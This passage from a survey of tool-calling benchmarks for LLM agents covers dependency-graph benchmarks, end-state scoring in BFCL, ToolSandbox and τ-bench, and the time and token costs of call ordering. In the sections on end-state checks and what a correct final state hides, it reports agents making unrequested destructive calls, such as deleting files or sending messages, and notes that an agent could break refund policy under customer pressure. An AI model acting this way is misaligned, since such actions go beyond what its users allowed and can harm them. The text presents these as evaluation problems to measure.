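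*Can Graph Learning Improve Planning in LLM-based Agents?* (Wu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) counted how often models doing the same kind of planning produced dependencies that did not exist in the tool graph. The models tested, which are also now obsolete, did this more often with 260 possible subtasks than with HuggingGPT's 23.

Shen and colleagues also report that GPT-4 got the whole graph right for 96% of tasks with one tool, 60% with three, 42% with five and 25% with eight. But a chain gets deeper with every tool added, so these figures don't show whether size or depth caused the decline.

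### Arrows that show only order

TaskBench's daily-life domain includes services such as web search and shopping. Its tool graph has 40 tools and 1,560 arrows (40 × 39), so every tool has an arrow to every other tool. Shen and colleagues allowed any two tools in this domain to be linked because they wanted the arrows to represent order in time. An arrow from ordering flowers to booking a taxi would mean that the flowers are ordered first, even though the taxi booking doesn't use any output from the flower order.

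In this domain, GPT-4 chose the right tools about equally well for chains and branching graphs, with node F1 scores of 97.1 and 96.4, but its edge F1 was 83.5 for chains and 42.0 for branching graphs. In the other two domains, where arrows carry data, it did no worse on branching graphs than on chains.

This is probably because a request can express a chain with words such as "first" and "then", but a more complicated order is hard to put into a natural sentence. The order can't be inferred from the tools either, because none of them needs another's output. A model might reasonably treat two such calls as independent, but the missing arrow would count as an error when its graph is compared with the reference.

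Later designers have separated the two kinds of arrow. *ParaAgent* (2026) describes a graph of 50,011 tools in which a "hard" link means that one tool needs a value or state that another produces. A "soft" link marks an order that often makes sense but isn't mandatory. The designers shortlisted pairs of tools that looked compatible, and language models then voted on those pairs, finding 43,087 hard links and 104,416 soft ones. About seven in ten links are soft, so a benchmark that treated every link as compulsory would impose many orderings that a particular task might not need.

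Some hard links are still order dependencies rather than data dependencies, as when an agent has to save a file before emailing it.

### Nested calls and plan graphs

*NESTFUL* (Basu, Abdelaziz and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark of more than 1,800 tasks in which at least one call uses the result of another. Most are mathematical word problems, which average five calls, and the rest use general Python functions and average two.

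One problem is to find the radius of a painted circle that covers half of a square poster with sides of 3.4 feet. The reference solution calculates the area of the square, divides it by 2, divides the result by π and takes the square root, which gives 1.3564 feet.

In the main test, the model writes all four calls before any of them runs. Each call has a label, and a later call refers to an earlier result by that label. For instance, the first division takes `$var_0.result$` as an argument, and the harness replaces this with the area of the square. A model usually needs a separate step after each data dependency, but not when the harness supports such labels.

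The best model in 2024, GPT-4o, reproduced the entire reference sequence in 28% of tasks and reached the right answer in 60%. To explain the failures, Basu and colleagues treated each solution as a dependency graph. The best models reached the right answer about 75% of the time when a task had one dependency, but much less often when it had two or more. They also did worse when a call combined two earlier results than when it used only one. For example, to find the difference between the squares of 4 and 3, the subtraction call needs the results of both squaring calls.

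That comparison changes both how many results a call uses and how many calls the task needs. Combining two results in one call takes at least three calls in total, while using one result takes only two. The models may have struggled with combining the results, or just with the extra call.

*OrchDAG* (Lu, Liu and Dong, 2025) avoids some of this confusion by using a task generator that lets the user set the graph's height and width. The generator takes real tools from existing datasets, draws a random graph with the required dimensions, and has a language model invent further tools to fill it. At least one output of each tool becomes an input to another tool under a different name, as often happens in commercial software. For example, one tool might return a `city_name` that the next tool takes as its `destination`.

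The tested model must write out the whole plan as a graph. GPT-4o did this correctly in 18% of attempts with no examples and 24% with three examples. Claude 4, a newer model, scored 15% and 22%. The test graphs averaged 2.7 in height and 3.1 in width, which is not especially large.

A wrong arrow makes the whole plan wrong under this measure, so Lu and colleagues also devised a way to give partial credit when training models. It uses graph edit distance (GED), the smallest number of changes to nodes and arrows that turns one graph into another. If *g₁* is the predicted graph, *g₂* is the reference and ∅ is a graph with nothing in it, the credit is:

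1 − GED(*g₁*, *g₂*) / (GED(*g₁*, ∅) + GED(*g₂*, ∅))

Suppose a model plans the train to Oslo or Rome correctly but adds an unrelated hotel search. The reference has three calls and two arrows, and the prediction has four calls and two arrows. If every change counts equally, removing the hotel search takes 1 change, and deleting every call and arrow in both graphs would take 5 + 6 = 11. The plan scores 1 − 1/11, or about 0.91, whereas an exact comparison would give it 0.

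Accuracy on individual steps can be much higher than accuracy on complete graphs. When Lu and colleagues trained small models with an earlier reward that ignored the graph's structure, the models got between 52% and 61% of individual steps right but no complete graphs.

### FuncBenchGen's hidden graphs

Benchmarks built around realistic tools tend to have few deep graphs. *DisasterBench* (2026) divides its 233 tasks into nodes, chains and branching graphs, as TaskBench does, but only three of the tasks have a depth of 5 or more, which is too few to measure the effect of depth.

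Maekawa, Hassell and colleagues (2025) solved this problem in *Towards Reliable Benchmarking* by inventing all the functions. Their program, FuncBenchGen, generates a dependency graph to the researchers' specifications and turns each node into a function with a random name. The model has to find the value of a target variable. It receives the name of that variable, descriptions of the functions, and the values of one or more starting variables, but not the graph.

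In one example, the user asks for the value of `bujxye` and states that `mfmjsy` is 731. The function `func_yep` accepts a variable of `type_uxe` with `subtype_muw` and produces one of `type_beo` with `subtype_dej`. Another function, `func_ayj`, accepts the type and subtype that `func_yep` produces. The model has to infer from this match that it should call `func_yep` first and pass the result to `func_ayj`. Maekawa and colleagues found that the tasks were too easy in an earlier version because the output of one function had the same variable name as the input of the next.

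Every variable has a random three-digit value. A function returns the correct number only if the model supplies exactly the right inputs. Otherwise it returns a random wrong number with no error message, so a mistake can carry through the rest of the task undetected. The model may make several calls in each step, up to a total of twice the number required.

This design also prevents contamination, which occurs when a model has seen a benchmark's questions and answers in its training data or can find them on the web during the test. FuncBenchGen creates new functions, values and graphs for every evaluation, so a model cannot remember or look up the answer to a particular task, though it could still learn the general format from published examples.

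A designer chooses four numbers:

- the number of required functions
- the depth of the graph
- the number of connected distractors, which can accept the output of a required function but aren't needed
- the number of disconnected distractors, which have no link to any required function

To build a graph, the program first creates a chain of the chosen depth, ending at the target. It then adds the remaining required functions as inputs to functions already in the graph, without lengthening the longest chain. Next, it adds random arrows between required functions, and finally it adds the distractors.

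For the train request, a connected distractor might be a hotel search that accepts the chosen city. The agent might call it because it already has the city, but the booking doesn't need the search's output. A disconnected distractor might be a currency converter.

### Success by number of calls

Maekawa and colleagues tested seven models from 2025 on tasks with 5, 10 or 20 required calls. They included between 0 and 40 distractors and varied the depth from its minimum to its maximum. The table shows the percentage of tasks in which each model found the target value.

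| Model | 5 calls | 10 calls | 20 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 72.5 | 38.2 | 15.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.5 | 14.4 | 6.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31.5 | 13.8 | 7.2 |
| GPT-5 mini | 16.0 | 7.6 | 4.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 12.0 | 2.2 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0 | 8.2 | 3.8 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 11.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Some decline is inevitable, since every extra call is another chance to make a mistake. If GPT-5's error rate per call were the same for every task size, its 72.5% success rate with 5 calls would imply about 53% with 10 and 28% with 20. It actually achieved 38.2% and 15.0%, so individual calls became less reliable as the tasks grew. However, the averages for larger tasks include deeper graphs, because a graph with 5 calls can't have a chain of 10.

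Distractors don't explain the decline. Without any distractors, GPT-5 solved 80.0% of tasks with 5 calls, 28.9% with 10 and 14.0% with 20. Judging by the settings, these figures come from only 20, 45 and 50 tasks, so small differences from the table mean little. But the drop from 80% to 14% is far too large to be chance.

### Connected and disconnected distractors

Connected distractors lowered success for all the models and generally did more harm than disconnected ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse with disconnected distractors than with none, but GPT-5 did slightly better. Maekawa and colleagues suggest that the irrelevant functions may have prompted GPT-5 to plan more carefully.

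One of GPT-5's failures shows how a connected distractor can mislead an agent. In a task with ten required functions and ten connected distractors, GPT-5 obtained a value it needed from `func_hoj` on its fifth call. On its seventh and eighth calls, it ran two distractors, including `func_pbb`. It then called a required function with the output of `func_pbb` instead of the value it already had from `func_hoj`.

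The total number of tools is therefore a poor measure of how distracting a tool list is. Two benchmarks could each offer 30 tools, 20 of them unnecessary, and still differ greatly in difficulty if only one benchmark's unnecessary tools accept values from the solution. A designer needs the dependency graph to identify those tools.

### The effect of shape

FuncBenchGen can produce very different graphs with the same number of calls. With ten calls, the shallowest is a star, in which nine functions each supply a value to the tenth. It has a depth of 2 and a width of 9. The deepest is a single path with a depth of 10. (Maekawa and colleagues count arrows instead of calls, so they give these depths as 1 and 9.)

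GPT-5 solved nearly 90% of the stars but fewer than 30% of the graphs with depths between 5 and 9. Both sets of tasks needed ten calls, so they would get the same label if tasks were classified by number of calls. An overall score for ten-call tasks would depend heavily on how many were stars.

GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3 did slightly better on graphs with a depth of 9 or 10 than on those with a depth of 6 to 8. Maekawa and colleagues suggest that this is because the deepest graphs are closer to a single path, with fewer branches and so less to decide at each point. The smaller GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed no such improvement. With about 50 tasks at each depth, a success rate near 25% has a margin of error of roughly 12 percentage points, so the improvement may be due to chance.

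The much larger difference between stars and deeper graphs is reliable, but depth may not be its only cause. FuncBenchGen adds random extra arrows only where they don't increase the depth, so it can't add any to a star. A ten-call star therefore always has nine arrows, while a deeper graph can have many more. The limits on depth and width also make deeper graphs narrower. To isolate depth, a designer would have to fix the number of arrows too.

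Maekawa and colleagues ran another experiment in which the harness restated all the known values after every call. GPT-5 succeeded more often, which suggests that some failures came from losing track of values.

### Are invented functions a fair test?

In ordinary work, names and descriptions help an agent decide what to do. For example, a model can infer that booking a train requires a destination. It can't make such inferences in FuncBenchGen, which uses made-up names such as `func_yep`, `bujxye` and `type_beo`. Real services also tend to reject an invalid input with an error message, whereas FuncBenchGen returns a believable wrong number.

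Maekawa and colleagues reply that the structure of the tasks is realistic even though their content isn't. They give the example of a user who wants a sightseeing tour near their hotel and a taxi an hour after it ends. The agent has to find the hotel, search for tours nearby, choose one by date and availability, and book the taxi for the right time and place. Each call depends on earlier results, as in a FuncBenchGen graph.

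They also defend the types and subtypes as a simplified version of how real functions fit together. In a company's software, for example, many functions might accept any employee, but a function that counts the people someone manages needs an employee who is a manager. An agent has to make the same kind of distinction when using unfamiliar tools.

They use invented functions mainly so that a designer can change the graph in FuncBenchGen without changing the rest of the task. In most benchmarks, a task with a longer chain also has different tools, a different subject and a differently worded request, any of which could explain a lower score. Megagon Labs' *When Strong LLMs Fail at Tool Use*, a post from the company where Maekawa and colleagues work, adds that existing benchmarks make it hard to tell errors in multi-step reasoning from mistakes in carrying out calls or keeping track of values.

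This is a good defence of comparisons within FuncBenchGen, such as the one between connected and disconnected distractors, but a weaker defence of using the percentages as predictions. GPT-5's 15% success with 20 calls doesn't mean it would fail 85% of 20-call tasks in a booking system, where it could use the meaning of the names and respond to error messages. Familiar tools have the opposite problem, because a model may have learned common call sequences in training and can succeed without working out the dependencies.

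Some benchmark designers compromise, giving up some control in return for more natural tasks. OrchDAG starts from real tools and adds invented ones. TRAJECT-Bench uses tools modelled on commercial services and varies the number of parallel calls and the length of chains.

Some tasks have no single dependency graph that can be drawn before the agent starts, because nobody can list their calls in advance. More realistic names would not solve this problem, and Maekawa and colleagues leave conditions and repetition to future work. For example, a user might ask an agent to keep checking a sold-out train until a seat becomes free, then book it. The agent may need two calls or two hundred.

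## The third view: judge the result and leave the calls to the agent

An end-state check scores an agent only on the final condition of the simulated system, regardless of which calls it made. This lets designers score even an open-ended task, such as watching a sold-out train until a seat becomes free. If the customer ends up with one ticket for the right train in the booking system, the agent has done the job, whether it took two calls or two hundred.

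One reason to judge the result is that it is what the user wants. Someone who asks for a train ticket rarely cares whether the agent checked Oslo or Rome first. Several sequences of calls can usually produce the same ticket, so a scorer that accepts only one of them will mark some good work as wrong. In a long task, the agent also has to react when a payment fails or the customer changes the date, and the designer can't write down the right calls for such events beforehand.

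### Checking the train booking

For the request to book a train to whichever of Oslo and Rome is warmer, an end-state check could work like this:

1. The designer sets up a simulated booking system with a known starting state. The customer has 200 euros and no tickets, and the forecast tool always returns 9 degrees for Oslo and 17 for Rome.
2. The harness runs the reference solution on one copy of the system and records the final database. It now contains one ticket to Rome, a smaller balance and one fewer free seat.
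3. The harness resets the system to the same starting state and runs the agent until it stops.
4. The harness compares the two final databases, and the agent passes if they match.

| What the agent does | Result |
|---|---|
| Requests both forecasts at once, then books Rome | Pass |
| Requests the forecasts one at a time, then books Rome | Pass |
| Looks up a flight as well, then books Rome | Pass |
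| Books Rome without requesting any forecast | Pass |
| Books Rome twice | Fail |
| Books Oslo | Fail |

MCPAgentBench would give no credit for the run with the flight lookup, because its scores require exactly the reference calls. The end-state check passes that run, since the lookup did no harm, but it also passes the agent that guessed. A designer could catch the guess by running the task again with the temperatures swapped.

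The designer has to leave fields that differ by chance, such as a random booking number, out of the comparison. Answering a question like "How warm will Oslo be tomorrow?" changes nothing in the database, so an agent that did nothing would pass. For such tasks, the designer also has to check the agent's answer or the information it retrieved.

### BFCL moves to whole conversations

BFCL began in February 2024 with single-turn tasks. V3 added multi-turn conversations and state checks that September, according to G-REPA's *Gorilla*, a copy of the project's page.

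Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *CAREFUL-Bench*, examined the code and data behind these conversations. There are 200 of them, and they use eight simulated services, including a file system, a trading account and a travel agency, with 128 functions between them. BFCL runs the same 200 conversations in four categories:

| Category | What the designers change |
|---|---|
| Base | Nothing: the agent has every function and value it needs |
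| Missing function | The harness withholds a function that the agent needs and supplies it later |
| Missing parameter | The user leaves out a value and supplies it in the next turn |
| Long context | The conversation contains much more information |

These labels describe the conditions in which the agent works, not the pattern of its calls. One conversation can include single calls, independent calls and chains. Because the categories use the same conversations, a lower score in one is easier to explain than a gap between scores on two unrelated sets of tasks.

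The checker runs after every user turn and compares the visible state of each service with the state that the reference calls produce. It also requires every result from the reference calls to appear somewhere among the agent's results, in any order. EvalScope's *BFCL-v3*, a guide to running the benchmark, explains that comparing states suits calls that change something, such as creating a file, while comparing results suits calls that only read, such as looking up a stock price. Extra calls are not penalized unless the agent exceeds 20 steps in a turn. The code includes a test of the order of calls, but the developers have disabled it.

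BFCL is stricter than a pure end-state check because it also tests the results of the agent's calls. Suppose one tool returned the forecasts for Oslo and Rome together. An agent that used it would buy the right ticket but still fail, because its results would not include either of the two separate forecasts in the reference.

V4, released in July 2025, added web search and memory. These tasks suit the argument for judging results, since an agent can't write its second search query until it has read the results of the first. According to EvalScope's *BFCL-v4*, web search and memory together count for 40% of the overall score, multi-turn conversations for 30%, and tests of whether the model avoids calling irrelevant functions for 10%. The single-turn sets make up the remaining 20%, so a model that failed every Parallel task in them would lose less than 20 points overall.

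### Multi-turn scores in 2026

Patil and colleagues reported in 2025 that the best models excelled at single-turn calls, but that memory, decisions in changing conditions and long tasks remained difficult. Kovalenko and Redchych have newer multi-turn results from November 2026. They ran BFCL's software themselves, and their results are not entries on the official leaderboard. The table shows the percentage of conversations that each of five models they tested passed.

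| Model | Base | Missing function | Missing parameter | Long context | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-xLAM-2-8B | 77.0 | 72.0 | 64.5 | 67.0 | 70.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 71.5 | 66.5 | 55.5 | 66.0 | 64.9 |
| xLAM-2-3B | 72.5 | 57.5 | 57.5 | 45.0 | 58.1 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 58.0 | 49.5 | 42.5 | 46.5 | 49.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 52.0 | 46.5 | 35.5 | 31.5 | 41.4 |

All five models lost between 12 and 17 points when the user left out a value. Their losses varied much more with long context. Sonnet and xLAM-2-3B were within a point of each other on the base conversations, but with long context Sonnet lost 5.5 points and xLAM-2-3B lost 27.5. A developer can learn from these categories even though they don't describe call patterns.

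The table doesn't show how the strongest models perform. Kovalenko and Redchych had $100 for commercial models, enough for only these two, and their open models had at most 8 billion parameters. Small gaps also mean little, because when they ran the same open model twice under conditions that made no measurable difference, between 22 and 147 of the 800 results changed. Liu, Qian and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* that tool-calling scores can depend heavily on details that papers often leave out, such as the random seed, the system prompt and the template for multi-turn conversations.

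### Tools that fail until a setting changes

BFCL changes what the agent knows or which tools it has. *TOOLSANDBOX* (Lu, Holleis and colleagues, 2025) also changes the state of the system before the agent starts. It has 1,032 scenarios and 34 tools for tasks such as sending messages, setting reminders and checking the weather. Some tools work only under certain settings. For example, the agent can't send a message while cellular service is off, and it can't turn cellular service on while the device is in low battery mode.

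Suppose a user asks the agent to text a friend while cellular service is off. The agent looks up the friend's number and tries to send the message, but the tool returns a connection error. The agent then turns on cellular service and sends the message. The user never mentioned the setting and may not know about it.

The service must be on before the message can be sent, but the message uses no value from the change of setting, so these two calls have an order dependency. Looking up the number and sending the message have a data dependency. The minimal solution is three calls, with the same graph as the train to Oslo or Rome. If the service had already been on, two calls would have been enough. In low battery mode, the task would need four. So the pattern of calls depends on the starting state as well as on the request and the tools.

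Lu and colleagues write that an agent can discover these dependencies only through trial and error. A strict comparison of calls would penalise the failed first message, even though the agent learned from it what was wrong.

ToolSandbox has categories for single and multiple tool calls, but its other categories cover different sources of difficulty. One covers tasks that depend on settings. Another, which Lu and colleagues call canonicalization, covers tasks in which the agent must turn an expression such as "this Friday" into a date the tool accepts. In a third, the designers withhold a necessary tool to see whether the agent recognises that it can't do the task. A scenario can belong to several categories at once.

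### Customers and company policies

Sierra, a company that builds conversational agents, released τ-bench in June 2024. *Agentic Reasoning and Tool Integration for LLMs via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) says the agent serves a simulated customer of an airline or a shop and has to follow the company's policies while bringing the database to a predefined goal state. Lu and colleagues instead describe τ-bench as requiring one fixed sequence of actions. Checking the end state can also test whether the agent refuses requests that the policies forbid. If the rules forbid a refund, the goal state contains no refund, and an agent that gives in to an insistent customer fails.

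In early results, now outdated, agents based on GPT-4 solved fewer than half of the tasks, and about a quarter when they had to repeat the same task eight times, according to Sierra. In τ²-bench, from June 2025, the agent has to guide a user who can also act on the system. The March 2026 version, described in Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench*, added voice conversations and searches through large collections of company documents. A goal state can be wrong, as a reference sequence can, and this version also included corrections to existing tasks from outside contributors.

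### C3-Bench's three sources of difficulty

*C3-Bench* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) also groups tasks by what makes them hard, but it scores the agent's calls, not the final state. Each test is a series of one to four related requests. The first group of tests covers relationships between tools and includes parallel, serial and mixed tasks.

In the second group, the request leaves out information the agent needs. A user asks about the weather in New York and then says "How about traffic conditions?", so the agent has to get the city from the earlier request. In the third group, the agent also sees the calls that solved the earlier requests. The designers vary whether each request needs one tool, several tools, a question to the user or just conversation, and they cover every sequence of these types. They do this to test, for instance, whether an agent that has just made a series of single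 calls will keep making them when the next request needs something else.

To avoid penalising valid alternatives, Yu and colleagues work out every order of calls that the dependencies allow. In one example, an agent must create a presentation, find a ranking of popular films, look up the films' details and generate the slides. The details depend on the ranking, and the slides depend on both the details and the presentation. These dependencies allow five schedules, including those in which two calls share a step, and the agent can follow any of them.

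They tested 49 models, and the best scored 55.34 in 2025. They attribute a 28.7% fall in accuracy to dependencies between tools, 11.0% to reliance on distant information and 10.1% to each additional request. The 28.7% figure calls for caution because they describe parallel tasks as harder than serial ones, but their results show the opposite for nearly every model. GPT-4.1, for example, scored 58.6% on parallel tasks, 25.0% on serial ones and 20.2% on mixed ones. Every serial score is also a multiple of 6.25%, which suggests that the category contains only 16 tasks.

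### What a correct final state can hide

An agent that books Oslo by mistake, cancels and then books Rome may leave the database in the same state as an agent that booked Rome the first time. A real cancellation could have cost the customer a fee, but if the simulator doesn't model that fee, both agents pass.

Kovalenko and Redchych measured how often this happens in BFCL. They classified 24 of its 128 functions as destructive, meaning that a call can't be undone or affects someone else. Examples include overwriting a file, sending a message, booking a flight and pressing a car's brake pedal. They then replayed each model's calls and counted the destructive ones that were not in the reference solution. In their stricter score, a conversation passes only if BFCL's checker accepts it and the agent neither made such a call nor accidentally repeated a change.

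Under this score, Llama-xLAM-2-8B fell from 77.0% to 62.5% on the base conversations, because 29 of its 154 passes involved an unrequested destructive call or a repeated change. Claude Sonnet 5.5 fell only from 71.5% to 69.0% and took the lead. Averaged over all four categories, Sonnet scored 59.1% and Llama-xLAM-2-8B 53.6%. But the ranking of the 11 open models barely changed, so the final state was a reasonable guide to which of them were better overall.

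Comparing more of the state would catch some of these problems. Kovalenko and Redchych mention AppWorld, a benchmark that checks the final databases of nine applications for both intended and unintended changes. But no comparison can detect an effect that the simulator leaves out. In BFCL, contacting customer support changes nothing in the simulated system, so an agent could do it needlessly and still pass.

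BFCL's method also penalises agents that ask before making a destructive call. The reference solutions include such a call in 322 of the 734 turns in the base category, always without asking the user first. The simulated user follows a fixed script and never answers questions, so an agent that stops to ask "Shall I delete this file?" fails the turn. When Kovalenko and Redchych added a user who could answer, Claude Haiku 5.5's mean score rose from 49.1% to 53.5%, though most of its questions were requests for clarification rather than approval. Of the 712 conversations that needed a destructive call, it completed only six with the user's approval for every such call.

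This problem comes from the script. Other designers avoid it by having a language model play the user, but this introduces different errors. Lu and colleagues checked 1,032 conversations by hand and found that their simulated user made up information in about 7% of them and failed to follow its instructions in just under 1%.

### Invalid calls on the way to success

It is also hard to tell from an end-state check why an agent failed. If the customer has no ticket to Rome, the agent may have skipped a forecast, compared the temperatures wrongly or sent the booking tool a city name instead of a station code, and the database would look the same in each case.

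Rezaeian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Prefix Executability*, therefore recorded where each run first went wrong. They call a tool call executable if the tool is available, the arguments fit its schema, any values it refers to exist, and the system's current state allows the call. Their scoring software replays the agent's calls in order and stops at the first one that isn't executable. It doesn't compare the calls with a reference solution, so an agent can take any valid route.

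They tested four kinds of agent. One had no separate plan, and another wrote a plan but didn't have to follow it. The other two followed their plans, and in one a language model checked the plan before the agent made any calls. The table shows results with GPT-5.4 on 200 of BFCL's multi-turn conversations and on all 164 airline and retail tasks in τ³-bench. "Valid" is the percentage of runs with no invalid calls.

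| Agent | BFCL: success | BFCL: valid | τ³-bench: success | τ³-bench: valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No plan | 61 | 69 | 43 | 95 |
| Optional plan | 78 | 78 | 46 | 94 |
| Follows an unchecked plan | 94 | 47 | 51 | 93 |
| Follows a checked plan | 94 | 94 | 46 | 93 |

On BFCL, the two agents that followed a plan had the same success rate, but about half of the successes with an unchecked plan came after an invalid call. A developer who saw only the success rates would have no reason to prefer the agent with the checked plan. With the same design, the older Llama-4 Maverick succeeded in 148 of 200 conversations, and 138 of those successes came after an invalid call.

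On τ³-bench, the gap almost disappeared. At least 93% of GPT-5.4's runs were valid with every design, yet about half or more of them failed. So in most of these agents' failures, the system accepted every call. The system can execute a booking to Oslo or a destructive call that nobody asked for. How much a correct final state hides depends on the agent and the benchmark, and counting invalid calls won't reveal all of it.

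An invalid call is also not always a serious mistake. In one example from Rezaeian and colleagues, an agent tries to delete a contact using a phone number where the tool requires an identifier. The tool rejects the call and changes nothing. The agent then searches for the number, gets the identifier and deletes the right contact. The run counts as invalid from its first call, even though the mistake only added an extra step. The same would apply to the agent that learned from a failed message that cellular service was off.

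### Milestones and forbidden events

Designers who want to keep the agent's freedom can add checks on the way to the final state. Lu and colleagues do this with milestones, which are events that must happen at some point. For the text message, they define four:

- The cellular setting changes to on.
- The agent searches for the contact with the correct arguments.
- The agent calls the message tool with the correct arguments, after the first two milestones.
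- The message database contains the right number and roughly the right text.

The first two can happen in either order, and the agent can make other calls in between. Each milestone gets a similarity score from 0 to 1. The scoring software looks for the best match between the milestones and the events of the run that keeps the required order, then averages the scores. An agent that fully meets three of the four and misses the other entirely scores 0.75, and the developer can see which one it missed.

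Lu and colleagues also define "minefields", events that must not happen. In one scenario, the agent has to work out the time between two dates but has no tool that returns the current date. Any call to the function that calculates the difference would have to use an invented value. The final score is:

score = *M* × *I*

*M* is the average for the milestones, and *I* is 1 if the agent avoided every minefield and 0 if it triggered one. A single forbidden call therefore makes the score 0, even if the final state is correct. In the train example, a designer could forbid any booking to Oslo, so the agent that booked the wrong city and then cancelled would score 0.

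These additions take work, as one expert wrote each ToolSandbox scenario and another played the agent to test its milestones. Forbidden events can also detect only the mistakes the designer anticipated. Kovalenko and Redchych's method needs less foresight, because once people label the destructive functions, the software can count unrequested uses of them in any recorded run.

Milestones can also restrict how an agent completes a task, which end-state checks were meant to avoid. Two of the four milestones for the text message require a particular tool. If the friend's number also appeared in an old message, an agent could find it there and send the text correctly, but it would lose credit for not searching the contacts. A milestone that describes a change in the system, such as cellular service being turned on, lets the agent choose how to make that change.

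## The fourth view: treat call order as a question of time and cost

An agent that requests the Oslo and Rome forecasts one at a time still buys the right ticket, but the customer waits a little longer and the developer pays for an extra model response. This is the case for scoring call order separately. One score measures whether the agent did the job, and others measure how much time and money it used.

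Separate scores help a developer decide what to fix. An agent that books the wrong city needs better reasoning, while one that books the right city slowly may need only a different setting. Both agents score zero on Liu and colleagues' TEFS metric in MCPAgentBench, because it requires both correct calls and the right schedule.

*MCP-Bench* (2025) scores them separately. A language model rates each run from 1 to 10 on several points, including the accuracy of the arguments, the handling of dependencies, and "parallelism and efficiency". The efficiency rating still combines two kinds of waste. An agent gets 3 or less if more than 70% of its calls are redundant, or if it runs fewer than 30% of the independent subtasks in parallel. A slow run with no redundant calls can therefore score as low as one with mostly redundant calls.

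### Six seconds or four

Suppose each tool in the train example takes two seconds. An agent that makes its three calls one at a time spends six seconds on tools. If it requests both forecasts together and the harness runs them simultaneously, the forecasts take two seconds and the booking takes two more, for a total of four.

With ten candidate cities, the calls take 22 seconds one at a time, or four if the agent requests the forecasts together. But tool time can't fall below the duration of the slowest chain of dependent calls. If the Oslo forecast took five seconds and the other calls still took two, requesting the forecasts together would only reduce the total from nine seconds to seven, because the agent can't book until it has both temperatures.

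The model also takes time to write each response. If every response takes three seconds, including the final message to the customer, the agent that makes one call at a time writes four responses and finishes in 18 seconds (12 for the model and 6 for the tools). The agent that requests the forecasts together writes three responses and finishes in 13 seconds. Even if the harness ran the two forecasts in sequence, the second agent would finish in 15 seconds, still sooner than the first, because it writes one fewer response.

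Parallel calls don't speed up a serial task. *The Evolution of Tool Use in LLM Agents* describes one method that can, in which the agent predicts the tools' results, plans the later calls from those predictions, and goes ahead only if the predictions prove correct. For example, an agent could prepare a booking to Rome while waiting for the forecasts, and submit it only if Rome turned out to be warmer.

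### Paying for the same text again

Model providers charge by the token, a unit of text that is often a short word or part of one. The application resends the conversation at every step, so each extra step means paying again for text the model has already processed. *CARE-PO* (2026) points out that the cost of a call therefore compounds, because the model processes the call's result again at every later step.

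Suppose the instructions, tool descriptions and train request come to 2,000 tokens, and each call and its result together add 100. The table shows the input tokens for each response.

| Model response | One call at a time | Forecasts together |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Second | 2,100 | 2,200 |
| Third | 2,200 | 2,300 |
| Fourth | 2,300 | – |
| Total | 8,600 | 6,500 |

Both agents make the same three calls, but one uses about a third more input. If the opening text has *P* tokens and each call adds *r*, an agent that makes *n* calls one at a time uses this many input tokens, including those for its final reply:

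(*n* + 1)*P* + *r* × *n*(*n* + 1)/2

The second part grows roughly with the square of the number of calls. For the ten-city request, the formula gives 30,600 tokens, compared with 8,100 for an agent that looks up all ten cities together.

Issuing several calls in one step also reduces the model's output. A model often writes out some reasoning before each set of calls, and *W&D* (2026) notes that grouping the calls replaces several stretches of reasoning with one.

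The bill rises more slowly than the token count because many providers discount input they have recently processed. *E-Bench* (Zheng, Zou and colleagues, 2026) lists prices for eleven models, and a repeated token costs between 1% and 25% as much as a new one.

### Planning the calls as a graph

Scheduling tool calls from a dependency graph goes back to LLMCompiler, a system described in *An LLM Compiler for Parallel Function Calling* (2023). The model first plans the calls and identifies the dependencies between them. The software can then start every call whose inputs are ready, without running the model after each result to choose the next step.

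For the train request, the software would start both forecasts immediately and wait for them to finish before booking. The plan would also need a way to compare the temperatures, because the destination depends on the result.

*Toward Efficient Agents* (2026) describes several later systems that build on this one. LLM-Tool Compiler merges similar operations while the agent is running, which increases the number of parallel calls. CATP-LLM accounts for the cost of running each tool when planning.

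These systems use the dependency graph to save time, whereas TaskBench and FuncBenchGen use it to describe or score a task. A benchmark can do both by using the graph to find the shortest possible schedule and then reporting how much longer the agent took.

### TPS-Bench: long runs and short ones

*TPS-Bench* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports task completion, time and token use together. Its 200 tasks draw on 141 tools from 15 MCP servers. Language models generated and combined the subtasks, and people checked the results. The easier tasks join up to five loosely related subtasks, such as checking tomorrow's weather and recommending autumn recipes. The harder ones contain up to 50 subtasks, with strict dependencies between them.

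The agent first chooses at most ten tools. It then splits the task into subtasks, works out their dependencies and makes its calls. Its instructions encourage it to run independent subtasks in parallel. Since the tasks have no standard answer, Gemini 2.5 Flash judges what share of the subtasks the agent completed. These completion scores correlated with human scores at 0.84. Xu and colleagues separately record the number of steps, the tokens and the total time.

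The table shows their results on the harder tasks.

| Model | Completion (%) | Steps | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5 | 64.72 | 35.0 | 217.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 62.03 | 6.0 | 343.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 56.72 | 3.1 | 226.2 |
| Kimi-K2 | 52.29 | 19.7 | 216.5 |
| GPT-4o | 45.08 | 2.5 | 76.8 |
| QwQ-32B | 29.36 | 1.05 | 171.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 26.75 | 2.4 | 42.0 |

Xu and colleagues contrast GLM-4.5, which worked through long sequences of calls, with GPT-4o, which made more of its calls in parallel. GLM-4.5 completed almost 20 percentage points more of the work but took nearly three times as long. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so its scores are only of historical interest, but the comparison still illustrates a common mistake.

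This comparison can't show that parallel calling caused GPT-4o's failures. The two models also differ in their training, their size and how much they reason before acting, and any of these could explain the gap. The other rows don't show a simple link between the number of steps and the share of work completed either. Qwen3-32B took only slightly more steps than GPT-4o and completed 57% of the work, while Kimi-K2 took almost 20 steps and completed 52%.

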